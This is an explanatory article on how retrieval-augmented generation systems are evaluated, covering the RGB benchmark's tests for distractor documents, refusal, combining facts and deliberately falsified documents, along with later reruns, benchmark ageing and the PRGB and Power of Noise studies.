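# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation for noise robustness, negative rejection, information integration and counterfactual robustness

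## Retrieval-augmented generation and the ways retrieval fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection of documents, and a language model, called the reader, answers a question with the retrieved documents in its prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term, and RAG has since become the usual way to make a model answer from text it never saw in training.

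The method exists because a model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends. A model trained in spring cannot report what happened in autumn, and no public training set contains a company's client files. Further training can add such knowledge, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that it requires access to the model's weights, which many commercial providers withhold, and can damage the model's existing abilities. Changing a document collection is much easier, and Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing their system's collection updated what it could answer.

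### One question through the system

Before a retrieval-augmented system can answer questions, its builder cuts the documents into short passages and stores them in an index, a data structure that makes them quick to search. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Cutting can separate facts that are needed together. Suppose someone asks who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. If the headline with the year is in one passage and the sentence naming Annie Ernaux is in the next, neither passage answers the question by itself.

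The retriever scores the passages against the question. Sparse retrieval, such as the standard BM25 formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. It works well for rare names and badly for paraphrase. Dense retrieval uses a trained model to turn the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then looks for the passages nearest to the question. Many systems run both and merge the rankings. Some add a reranker, a slower and more precise model that reorders the candidates before the top few go into the prompt.

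Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the standard dense version in two lines. For a question q and a collection D of documents D₁ to D_N,

R(q, D) = Top-k of { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here E is the encoder that produces the vectors, σ is a similarity function such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and R returns the k documents with the highest similarity. The reader F then produces the answer y from the question, those k documents and an instruction P. The retrieved documents make up the context and are the only part of the collection the reader receives, so a document about Ernaux that ranks below the cut-off cannot affect the answer.

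The 2020 system combined its documents differently. Its reader took the question together with one passage at a time, and the system added up the resulting probabilities, weighting each by the retriever's score for that passage:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer and z runs over the top k passages. The usual practice now is simply to paste all the passages into one prompt. This needs no change to the model and works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, but it leaves the reader to sort good passages from bad ones in a single reading.

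Some of the retrieved documents will usually be bad, because the function σ measures resemblance, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. For example, a news report on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Abdulrazak Gurnah, shares almost every word with the question about the 2022 prize. A document that is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer is called a distractor, and one that contains the correct answer is called an answer-bearing document.

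How often the retriever misses depends heavily on the questions. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked 59 questions about clinical guidelines, and their best retriever put the answer in its top three passages for 57.6% of them. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used research questions that their original writers had deliberately made hard to look up. With the full question as the query, the best of five retrievers placed 14.5% of the relevant documents in its top five, and BM25 placed 1.2%. Newer systems reduce this problem by letting the model write its own queries and search again when the first results are poor, though the reader still has to judge the results of each search. GPT-5 made more than twenty searches per question in *BrowseComp-Plus*.

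### Parametric knowledge

A reader's parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights, with no document in the prompt. Lewis and colleagues found evidence of it in their own system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A program that could only copy spans from the passages would have scored zero on those cases. How much retrieval helps also depends on how much parametric knowledge the model has. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), adding retrieved Wikipedia text to the prompt significantly improved the smaller models' performance.

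For the Nobel question, a model whose training data ends in the summer of 2022 has no parametric knowledge of the answer, so it depends entirely on the documents. A model trained on later data can name Ernaux without the documents, and a correct news report then agrees with its parametric knowledge. If a document names someone else, it contradicts that knowledge, which is called a knowledge conflict. The term also covers contradictions between two documents.

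A retrieved document can conflict with a model's weights because the document is false or because the model is out of date. For example, a model trained in early 2023 may still name Annie Ernaux as the most recent Nobel laureate in literature, while an accurate report from a later year gives a different name. The model should reject a false document but trust an accurate, newer one. Since both disagree with its weights, it needs a further clue, such as a date or the reliability of the source, to tell them apart.

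### Four situations

The right response depends on what the retriever returns. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RGB benchmark, distinguished four abilities and gave them the names that much of the later literature uses.

Suppose first that the prompt contains five retrieved documents, and only one reports Ernaux's prize. The other four concern the 2021 award or speculation from the weeks before the announcement. The reader should still answer "Annie Ernaux", as it would if given only the relevant document. RGB calls this ability noise robustness. It is difficult because the distractors contain other names in sentences structured like the one with the answer.

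When retrieval returns only distractors, the model should say that the available information does not support an answer. RGB calls this negative rejection. Suppose the question is who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. A model that answers "Abdulrazak Gurnah", the 2021 winner, has matched the prize but overlooked the year. If it answers "Annie Ernaux" from its training, the case is harder to judge, because the answer is true but the documents do not support it. Whether that is a failure depends on what the system is for. An answer from outside the documents may be welcome to someone settling a quiz question, but not to someone checking what a contract contains.

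Some questions require combining information from several documents, which is called information integration. If the question becomes "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2021 and in 2022?", one report may name Gurnah and another Ernaux, and the reader should give both names with the right year for each. The Gurnah report was a distractor for the original question but contains part of the answer to this one, so whether a document is a distractor depends on the question. Because an answer may be spread across documents, a reader cannot deal with distractors by keeping only the best document.

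Last, a document may state a false answer. For example, someone could replace Ernaux's name in the news report with that of the novelist Haruki Murakami. A document altered or written in this way is called a counterfactual document. Under RGB, the model should point out the error and give the correct answer, which is called counterfactual robustness. Chen, Lin and colleagues limited this test to questions that the model should be able to answer without documents, and their instructions warned the model that documents might contain errors. Both choices are reasonable. A model trained before October 2022 could detect the error in the Murakami report only from a second document or something odd in the text itself.

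This last ability is also the most debatable goal of the four. The premise of RAG is that the documents contain information the model lacks, and Chen, Lin and colleagues concede that correcting the documents contradicts this premise. A model that always answered from its own knowledge instead of the documents would pass the Murakami test but be useless for questions about yesterday's news.

### Testing the reader and testing the whole system

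Researchers can test a RAG system in two ways. In a reader test, the experimenter chooses the documents and puts them directly in the prompt, without using the retriever. Every model gets the same context, so differences in score come from the models. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, such as by adding a distractor, removing the answer or swapping a name. The four situations above are conditions of this kind. In a test of the whole system, the retriever finds the documents itself, so the score reflects what a user would get. However, as Tang and colleagues observe, a score based on final answers alone does not show whether the retriever failed to find the evidence or the reader ignored it.

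The same model can score very differently when it has to search for documents and when it is given them. Chen, Ma and colleagues could test both because they had people verify the supporting documents for 830 questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 14.58% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, 35.42% with a strong dense retriever, and 93.49% when it was given all the supporting documents. The open model Qwen3-32B answered 10.36% with the dense retriever and 83.25% with the documents supplied. GPT-4.1 scored more than three times as high as Qwen3-32B with the dense retriever, but only about ten points higher when both were given the documents.

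The retriever accounts for only part of that gap, because in the search conditions the models also had to think of the right queries and saw only the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of each document. The 93.49% comes from a prompt with no distractors, so it doesn't measure noise robustness.

A single accuracy figure can mislead in the other direction too, by making a system look better grounded than it is. In the clinical guideline test, Sivakumar and colleagues measured 71% accuracy for a system built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. But the retriever had found the answer for only 57.6% of the questions. On a set of 59, that is roughly 42 correct answers against 34 questions with the answer in the context, so at least eight correct answers came from somewhere else. The weights are the likely source, since the same model scored 35% with no documents at all. (Some of the eight may be passages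 that held the answer in wording the automatic check missed.)

Sivakumar and colleagues also classed 49.2% of the responses as effective use of the context, 33.9% as lucky guesses made without the answer in the context, and 8.5% as "information blindness", where the answer was there but the reader failed to use it. The sorting relied on another model's rating of whether each response was faithful to the passages, and didn't check whether the response was correct. The first two groups add up to 83.1%, well above the 71% accuracy, so some of the responses classed as "effective" or "lucky" must have been wrong. The breakdown is still more useful to a developer than the accuracy figure, because a missing passage calls for work on the retriever, while an unused one calls for work on the reader or its instructions.

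Tang and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions on the same questions: no documents, the documents the retriever found, and documents known to contain the answer. The first shows what the model can answer from its weights alone, and the gap between the second and third shows roughly how much poor retrieval lowers accuracy. Even with the right document, a model may answer correctly without using it, so an experimenter has to remove or falsify the document and see whether the answer changes.

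### Scoring the responses

All these percentages depend on a rule for deciding whether a response is correct. Exact matching, as RGB uses the term, counts a response as correct if it contains a given string, here "Annie Ernaux". This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it would reject "Ernaux" and accept "the documents do not mention Annie Ernaux". Many older datasets apply a stricter rule under which the whole response must equal the reference answer, so "93.5%" fails if the reference is "93.5". Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* that scores under this stricter rule had a correlation of only 0.22 with human judgements of the same answers.

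The main alternative is a model judge, a second language model that receives the question, reference answer and response, and labels the response correct or incorrect. The best judge that Ho and colleagues tried reached an average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items from the answers of recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those are short factual answers, and judges do worse elsewhere. Across 13 medical studies reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judge and expert ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), only 27 of 54 judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. A model judge's scores therefore mean little until the judge has been checked against human labels on the same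 kind of answer.

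## The RGB benchmark and its four tests

RGB tests only the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved documents. Chen, Lin and colleagues chose the documents, put five in each prompt and varied only which five they used. They released the benchmark in 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024, with results for six models that are now outdated. Researchers still test new systems on it, and interpreting their scores requires knowing how the questions and documents were created.

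### From a news story to a test question

Chen and colleagues started from news articles that were recent in 2023, because they wanted questions that models could not answer from their weights. For each article, they had ChatGPT (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo) extract an event, write a question about it and supply the answer. This step also removed articles that reported no event. A report on the 2022 Nobel Prize for Physiology or Medicine, for example, became a question about who won it, with "Svante Pääbo" and "Svante Paabo" as accepted answers. People then checked the answers and removed questions that a search engine handled badly. Removing those questions is harmless in a test of the reader, but it means that RGB cannot measure how often retrieval fails.

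For each question, Chen and colleagues used Google to fetch ten web pages, kept the snippets that the search interface returned with them, and cut the text of the pages into chunks of at most 300 tokens. They used a dense retrieval model to select the 30 chunks closest to the question and pooled these with the snippets. They then split the pool into documents that contain the answer, labelled "positive", and distractors, labelled "negative". The distractors are realistic because they come from pages that Google returned for the same question.

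The noise robustness and negative rejection tests draw on the same document pools and use the 600 base questions, 300 in English and 300 in Chinese. For noise robustness, Chen and colleagues varied the number of distractors among the five documents from zero to four, which gives noise ratios of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For negative rejection, all five documents are distractors.

The information integration test needed new questions, so Chen and colleagues rewrote base questions so that each answer had more than one part. For example, "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about the winners in 2022 and 2023. There are 200 of these questions, again half in each language.

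The counterfactual test has another 200 questions. It requires the model to know the answers already, so the questions could not come from recent news. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions that it could answer from its own knowledge, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. They verified the answers, retrieved documents as before, and then edited the documents by hand to replace the right answers with wrong ones. In the paper's example, a document about the 2004 Olympic Games lists New York as the host. Because ChatGPT wrote questions it could already answer, it had an advantage over the other five models.

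### One instruction for every test

All four tests use the same instruction, in English and Chinese versions. It warns the model that the documents may contain noise or factual errors, and tells it to give the correct answer if the documents contain it. If they don't, the model should reply, "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." If some of the documents are inconsistent with the facts, it should write, "There are factual errors in the provided documents," and add the correct answer.

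Suppose a model knows from memory that Annie Ernaux won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. If it is asked who won and given five reports about the 2021 prize, it should refuse to answer. If it is given a report that Haruki Murakami won in 2022, it should use its memory to correct the report. So the model may use its memory to contradict a document but not to supply an answer that the documents lack. That policy is fairly subtle to convey in a few sentences of prompt, and a model can fail either test by misreading what the prompt permits.

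Chen and colleagues score the responses with four measures:

- Accuracy, for noise robustness and integration, is the share of responses that are correct by exact matching.
- The rejection rate is the share of all-distractor prompts to which the model responds with the fixed refusal sentence.
- The error detection rate is the share of counterfactual prompts to which the model responds with the fixed error sentence.
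- The error correction rate is the share of detected errors for which the model also gives the right answer.

Models often refuse in their own words, which exact matching misses, so Chen and colleagues added a second score for rejection and error detection that uses ChatGPT as the judge. They do not report comparing its judgments with human labels.

### What the models of 2023 scored

The English results for the first three abilities were as follows, in percent.

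| Model | Accuracy, no distractors | Accuracy, noise ratio 0.8 | Refusals, exact sentence | Refusals, judged | Integration, no distractors | Integration, noise ratio 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 76.00 | 24.67 | 45.00 | 55 | 34 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67 | 70.67 | 9.00 | 25.00 | 45 | 35 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 57.33 | 10.33 | 41.33 | 34 | 21 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67 | 60.33 | 17.00 | 33.33 | 60 | 43 |
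| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 73.67 | 31.00 | 35.67 | 55 | 37 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33 | 64.67 | 5.67 | 32.33 | 40 | 24 |

Noise robustness had the best results of the four tests. ChatGPT answered 289 of the 300 English questions (96%) correctly when all five documents contained the answer, and 90% when three of the five were distractors. Most of the decline came with the fourth distractor, when accuracy fell to 76%. Because the total stays at five documents, the fourth distractor also leaves only one document with the answer, so the drop isn't purely an effect of distraction.

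The wrong answers had recognisable causes. Asked whom Iga Swiatek beat in the Qatar Open final, ChatGLM2-6B answered Ons Jabeur, whom Swiatek had beaten at the US Open according to a distractor document. The correct answer, Anett Kontaveit, was in another document, but much further on than the mention of the Qatar Open. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, the same model answered "Apple Reality Pro", which journalists had predicted before the launch, although another document gave the real name, Vision Pro. For Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, it gave $16.86 billion, which was the revenue from cars only, instead of the total of $18.76 billion. Each wrong answer was of the right type and appeared in a sentence that nearly matched the question.

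Refusal went much worse. The best judged rejection rate was ChatGPT's 45% in English, so in more than half of the cases where no document had the answer, the best model gave one anyway. ChatGLM2-6B, for instance, named Germany as the country with the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, from a document about the 2018 Games. (It was Norway.)

The scoring rule also changes the ranking. Qwen-7B-Chat leads with 31% when only the exact refusal sentence counts, but comes third when the judge decides what counts as a refusal, behind ChatGPT and ChatGLM2-6B. ChatGLM2-6B's rate rises from 10.33% to 41.33%. The gap between the two scores is wider in Chinese, where ChatGPT produced the required sentence for 5.33% of the questions and the judge found a refusal in 43.33%. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) object in *PRGB Benchmark* to the fixed refusal instruction because a model that follows instructions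 well will refuse more often, whatever its skill with documents. RGB's results support this objection at least for the exact-sentence score, which mostly measures whether a model copies a sentence. The judged score does not depend on exact wording, but it still depends on the model following the instruction to refuse.

On information integration, no model scored above 60% in English or 67% in Chinese, even without distractors. Each score comes from 100 questions, so Vicuna-7B led ChatGPT by only five answers. The loss in accuracy from distractors became statistically significant at a noise ratio of 0.4, compared with 0.8 on the single-answer questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents for one half of a question act as distractors for the other half, which would mean that an integration prompt is noisy even at a nominal ratio of zero.

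Of ChatGLM2-6B's mistakes in the prompts without distractors, 38% resembled the errors in the noise test. In 28%, the model gave one answer for both halves of the question, as when it put France and Germany in the same World Cup group. In another 28%, it answered only one half, naming the 2022 Super Bowl MVP but not the 2023 one. In the remaining 6%, it matched a correct fact to the wrong half, such as naming *CODA*, the Best Picture of 2022, as the 2023 winner. The last three groups, 62% of the errors, came from mishandling the question's two parts, and a better choice of documents would not have prevented them.

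#### False documents

For the counterfactual test, Chen and colleagues first asked the questions without documents and kept only models that answered more than 70% correctly. Only three of the twelve combinations of model and language passed: ChatGPT in both languages and Qwen-7B-Chat in Chinese.

Despite the warning in the instruction, both models' accuracy fell when the prompt contained false documents. ChatGPT fell from 89% to 9% in English and from 91% to 17% in Chinese, and Qwen-7B-Chat fell from 77% to 12% in Chinese. The judge counted an error as detected in only 7%, 3% and 4% of cases, respectively.

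The test is scored by how often a model still gives the right answer, so an accuracy of 9% doesn't show how many of the other 91% of responses repeated the planted answer. Some may have been refusals or different errors, and the published table doesn't separate these. Chen and colleagues conclude that models often trust false information over their own knowledge, which is the most natural reading of a fall this large, though the score doesn't measure it directly.

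The correction rates are based on far too few corrected errors to rank the models. ChatGPT's rate was 57.14% in English and 33.33% in Chinese, and Qwen-7B-Chat's was 25.00%. There are 100 questions in each language, so ChatGPT's 7% detection rate in English means it detected errors in seven responses, and it corrected four of them. (Exact matching found eight detections, but no whole number out of eight gives 57.14%, so the judged count must be the denominator.) One more corrected answer would have raised this rate to 71%. The other two rates are one out of three and one out of four. Across all three rows, the models corrected six errors in 300 prompts.

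In the English row, nine responses contained the right answer, but at most four of them came with a recognised warning about the documents. It seems that ChatGPT gave the right answer at least five times without mentioning that the documents disagreed. Those responses would have served a user well, but they don't count towards RGB's detection rate.

### The 2026 rerun

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, ran all four tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared RGB's ordinary set-up with GraphRAG, in which a language model extracts entities and relationships from the documents, links them into a graph and summarises closely connected groups. The model answering the question then works from this structured material. Amamou and colleagues built a separate graph for each question from its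 five documents.

In the ordinary set-up, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not decline as distractors replaced documents containing the answer. On integration, it scored 82% without distractors and 80% at a noise ratio of 0.4, whereas ChatGPT had dropped from 55% to 34%. The largest change was on the counterfactual test, where GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly without documents and 71% with false ones, a loss of 25 points, compared with 80 for ChatGPT. On rejection, however, no configuration reached 50%. GPT-4o-mini's best result was 42.66%, with GraphRAG and a prompt that told it to answer only from the documents.

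How comparable the two generations are depends on where the older numbers come from. Amamou and colleagues list baseline results for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Six of these match the results Chen and colleagues published for ChatGPT: the integration scores of 55, 51 and 34, the 9% accuracy with false documents, the 7% detection rate and the 57.14% correction rate (four of seven). Only the accuracy without documents differs, at 93% instead of 89%. A new run would be very unlikely to reproduce six figures exactly, so Amamou and colleagues probably copied them, though they don't say so. If so, the comparison is between a measurement from 2023 and one made for the new paper, possibly with a different judge, but no plausible difference in judging would explain the gap between 9% and 71%.

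The correction rates are a second problem. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini detected 77% of the errors and corrected 100% of those it detected. At least 77% of the responses should therefore contain the right answer, but the accuracy is 71%. The following figures, all for GPT-4o-mini with false documents, include the share of corrected responses obtained by multiplying the two published rates.

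| Set-up | Accuracy | Errors detected | Detected errors corrected | Implied corrected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB's ordinary set-up | 71.00 | 77.00 | 100.00 | 77.0 |
| GraphRAG, RGB's prompt | 11.11 | 16.16 | 81.25 | 13.1 |
| GraphRAG, its default prompt | 8.00 | 62.26 | 98.38 | 61.3 |
| GraphRAG, documents only | 0.00 | 62.62 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GraphRAG, documents and memory | 35.35 | 100.00 | 85.85 | 85.9 |

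RGB measures accuracy by matching an exact string, while a model judge can accept a correction in other words. That might explain the difference of six responses in the first row, but not the gaps between 61% and 8% or between 86% and 35%. The paper doesn't explain these gaps. Perhaps the judge accepted nearly any complaint about the documents as a correction, or the columns were calculated from different sets of responses. The 71% is the best figure to use because it comes from the simplest measure, and it would be better not to use the correction rates until someone reads the responses.

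In the GraphRAG rows, the documents-only prompt produced 0% accuracy, but every document in this test contained the false answer, so a model that followed the prompt could hardly have scored higher. The drop from 71% to 11% when GraphRAG was used with RGB's own prompt is more surprising. The graph may turn an altered fact into a clean entry and drop the surrounding text, where an inconsistency could have revealed the alteration. This explanation is speculative, but the result is a reason not to assume that tidier context makes a model more sceptical.

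GraphRAG raised GPT-3.5's integration score from 55% to 86.86% without distractors. Part of that gain must come from having a stronger model read the documents beforehand, because GPT-4o-mini extracted the entities for every graph, including those GPT-3.5 answered from. When GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, the best GraphRAG variant added about six points, and the variant with RGB's prompt scored slightly below the ordinary set-up.

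### How a fixed test set ages

GPT-4o-mini's flat noise curve could mean either that it picks the right document out of five better than ChatGPT did or that it hardly needs the documents. RGB's questions concern events of 2022 and 2023, and a model released in 2024 could easily have learned about them in training. Amamou and colleagues attribute the model's steadiness to its encoded knowledge. If they are right, the noise test no longer measures noise robustness for this model, and the score alone would not show this.

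The meaning of the rejection test has changed more drastically. In 2023, a model that answered after receiving five documents about the wrong year had usually taken its answer from a distractor or made it up. A newer model given the same documents may give the true answer from memory, and RGB counts both responses as failures to refuse. A low rejection rate may now mean only that the model learned the news of 2022 in training and doesn't treat the instruction as a ban on answering from memory. We can't tell which explanation applies to GPT-4o-mini's 42.66% rejection rate without reading the answers it gave when it didn't refuse.

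Integration questions become dated in the same way, since a model may remember both Super Bowl winners. The counterfactual questions are an exception because they were always meant to be answerable from memory. With each generation, more models meet the 70% threshold for taking that test.

*NeoQA* (2025) gives direct evidence that news passes into models in this way. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, without any documents, on weekly multiple-choice news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024. The model did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI gave December 2023 as the end of its training data. An official cut-off date is therefore a poor guide to which questions are still safe to use.

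Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, call the process benchmark ageing and measured it in three widely used question sets. Without documents, GPT-5 answered 50% of the questions in HotpotQA, 63% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 75% in QASC. Supplying the correct documents for QASC added only 18 points, so a perfect retriever could not have improved the score by more than that, and the differences between real retrievers would be smaller. These sets are older than RGB, and their percentages don't apply to it. Running RGB's base questions once with an empty context would give its own figure. Amamou and colleagues report accuracy without documents only for the counterfactual set, where a high score is expected.

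Such a run would also allow a simple fix, which is to discard every question that the model answers without documents and test it on the rest. But the remaining set shrinks with each new model and becomes less typical. It will contain the most obscure questions and any whose reference answer is wrong.

RGB had errors of that kind. In March 2024 its developers released refined files for the base questions in both languages, removing incorrect positive and negative documents, adding some documents that contain the answer and correcting some inaccurate answers. If a document labelled negative contains the answer, a model that correctly answers from it fails the rejection test. The results published in 2023 predate the refined files, so scores on the new version are not strictly comparable with them. The refinement kept the same events, so it did not address the benchmark's ageing.

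Replacing the questions regularly would solve the problem, but it takes work. FreshQA, a set of roughly 600 questions about changing facts, relies on people to update its answers, which *OKBench* (2025) describes as costly and dependent on a single team. Another solution is to invent the facts. *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* (2026) used a language model to write documents about entities and events that don't exist, so they can't have been in any model's training data.

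Liu and colleagues kept the structure of existing questions but used a program to replace the people, places and works in each question and its documents with unfamiliar ones of the same type. The program then tests each new question on a model three times without documents and rejects the question if any response is correct. On the altered HotpotQA questions, GPT-5 scored 1.4% without documents. With the right documents it scored 43%, compared with 84% on the original questions. Liu and colleagues designed the method to preserve difficulty, and the drop of about 40 points casts some doubt on whether it does. Memory must have helped GPT-5 with the original questions even when it had the documents, but some of the generated questions may also be defective.

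### PRGB: changing the fact and asking again

PRGB, short for Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark, is the most developed attempt to separate a model's use of documents from its memory in an RGB-style test. Tan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, began with 16,033 facts about entities from Wikipedia, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (2016 Olympics, host country, Brazil). They replaced the value with a placeholder and had two language models write a document around it. At test time, a program replaces the placeholder with one of several candidate values of the same type, and that value becomes the correct answer. If the inserted value is Canada, a model that answers "Brazil" has used its memory and gets no credit.

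Each question runs three times with three different inserted values, and the score is the average. A lucky guess or a remembered fact can match one value but is unlikely to match all three. The method also stays useful longer than a news test, because the inserted values would still differ from the facts in the set even if a future model learned all of them.

The set contains 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions in three groups. Filtering questions require finding one fact among distractors, combination questions require several facts, and reasoning questions require an inference from the documents. Weak distractors concern an unrelated entity. Moderate ones concern another entity in the same category as the right one, such as a different Olympic Games. Hard ones make a general statement about the whole category that may conflict with the specific fact. The standard prompt includes four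 weak distractors, four moderate ones and one hard one.

Tan and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 84.89%, with 94.89% on filtering, 85.32% on combination and 76.09% on reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 82.96%. GPT-4o scored 60.89%, below the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 63.16%. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped considerably. Qwen3-30B rose from 65.38% to 79.09% with its reasoning mode on. As in RGB, picking out a single fact among distractors was easier than combining several facts.

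GPT-4o ranks low partly because of how PRGB scores responses. PRGB checks whether the required keywords appear, and Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 models tended to shorten a full date to the month and year. A smaller model that copies the date verbatim gets the point. But GPT-4o also made mistakes. When asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March, it answered with the date a distractor gave for a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin.

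Tan and colleagues kept the number of distractors at five, varied only their grade, and showed that the grade affects scores. On the Chinese filtering questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.33% with five weak distractors and 80.83% with one weak, three moderate and one hard. The 72-billion-parameter version fell only from 95.58% to 92.92%. The two models scored almost the same with weak distractors, so a benchmark that used random passages as noise would not have shown the difference between them.

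In repeated runs that changed only the inserted value, the Qwen2.5 models answered correctly for some values and incorrectly for others on about 30% of the questions. Remembered facts may interfere more with some values than with others, though ordinary variation between runs and values that are hard to match as strings could also contribute. RGB asks each question only once, so it records a plain success or failure even when a different name or date would have reversed the result.

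PRGB does not replace RGB's four tests. It has no refusal test, and it rewards models for repeating the values it inserts, most of which are untrue. RGB's counterfactual test counts repeating an untrue value from a document as a failure. A change that raises a model's score on one benchmark could therefore lower it on the other, unless the model infers from the prompt which behaviour the user wants.

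## Answering correctly among irrelevant documents (noise robustness)

Irrelevant documents differ in how closely they relate to the question. Some are close to it but don't answer it. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage on the colour of Napoleon's first wife's horse, retrieved for a question about the colour of Napoleon's own horse. Passages about a similar person, or about the same event in another year, also belong to this group. A biography of Napoleon that never mentions his horse shares only the topic, and an article on the version history of Android is random text, unrelated to the question.

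Some irrelevant documents also contain something that looks like an answer. Speculative text gives a hedged answer ("the horse may have been grey"), and outdated text gives one that used to be true. RGB's developers traced the errors in their noise test to distant information, uncertain evidence (such as the rumoured headset name "Apple Reality Pro") and confused concepts. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes outdated text with fake news as counterfactual noise, because a reader who trusts either will give a wrong answer.

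### Separating distraction from repetition

RGB always puts five documents in the prompt, so raising the noise ratio replaces documents that state the answer with distractors. A model could lose accuracy because it sees more distractors or because it sees the answer fewer times.

ChatGPT scored 76% on RGB's English questions when given one document containing the answer and four distractors. We can estimate how much the lost repetition could explain by assuming that distractors had no effect and that the model missed the answer in each document containing it 24% of the time, independently of the others. With n such documents, it would then answer correctly with probability 1 − 0.24ⁿ.

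| Answer-bearing documents out of five | Accuracy if only repetition mattered | ChatGPT on RGB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 90 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 76 |

This imaginary model is immune to distraction, yet its accuracy falls in the same pattern as ChatGPT's, with most of the drop at the end. Real oversights aren't independent, since a question that is hard to match with one document is often hard to match with the next. The calculation therefore shows only that we can't tell from RGB's curve whether distraction or repetition caused the decline, without proving that it was repetition.

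An experimenter can keep exactly one answer-bearing document in every prompt and ask the same questions with that document alone, then with one, two and four distractors added. Because the answer-bearing document stays the same, a fall in accuracy can't come from having fewer documents that repeat the answer.

A drop in accuracy after adding irrelevant documents could still come from the longer prompt, so careful experimenters also pad the shorter prompts with neutral text. *QMFOL* (2026) ran this check on logic problems with irrelevant statements mixed in. Adding 600 tokens of unimportant filler barely changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy, from 76.74% without distractors to 75.69%, whereas adding 20 distractors lowered it by 26.39%.

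In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested repetition more directly. They gave Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 five passages per question, then removed one passage, replaced it with a related but useless one, or inserted a second copy of it. Removal and replacement substantially reduced the number of correct answers, while duplication often left the answer unchanged, so an exact copy seems to help little. However, the documents in RGB that contain the answer come from different texts, and a second wording of a fact may help a model that misread the first.

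### Does random text help?

Cuconasu and colleagues used the fixed-document design on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. They gave each model the one passage known to contain the answer and added up to 18 others, which were either the top-ranked passages without the answer or random passages from Wikipedia. They also varied the position of the answer passage. The question always came at the end of the prompt, so the last passage was next to it. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, scored as follows, in percent.

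| Passages added | Related, answer last | Related, answer in the middle | Related, answer first | Random, answer last | Random, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | – | 45.9 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 34.7 |

A single related distractor lowered the model's accuracy by 11 to 14 points. With 18 distractors, accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer came last as when it was in the middle, so the results of a noise test that doesn't control the answer's position depend partly on chance. Using a different retriever, trained specifically on hard cases, did not reduce the harm. One of its distractors lowered accuracy to 40.7%, slightly below the 42.8% in the table.

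The paper is better known for its results with random passages. With 14 of them placed before the passage containing the answer, Llama 2 did slightly better than with that passage alone, and another small model, MPT-7B, rose from 21% to 29% accuracy. The improvement of "up to 35%" reported in the abstract is relative, and corresponds to a rise from about 19% to 25% when Cuconasu and colleagues added random passages to four retrieved ones. Even strings of random words helped. But the benefit depended on the number and position of the passages. One random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about eight or nine points, and several placed after the answer-bearing passage lowered it by about 20. A third model, Falcon-7B, lost accuracy whenever random passages were added to the answer-bearing one.

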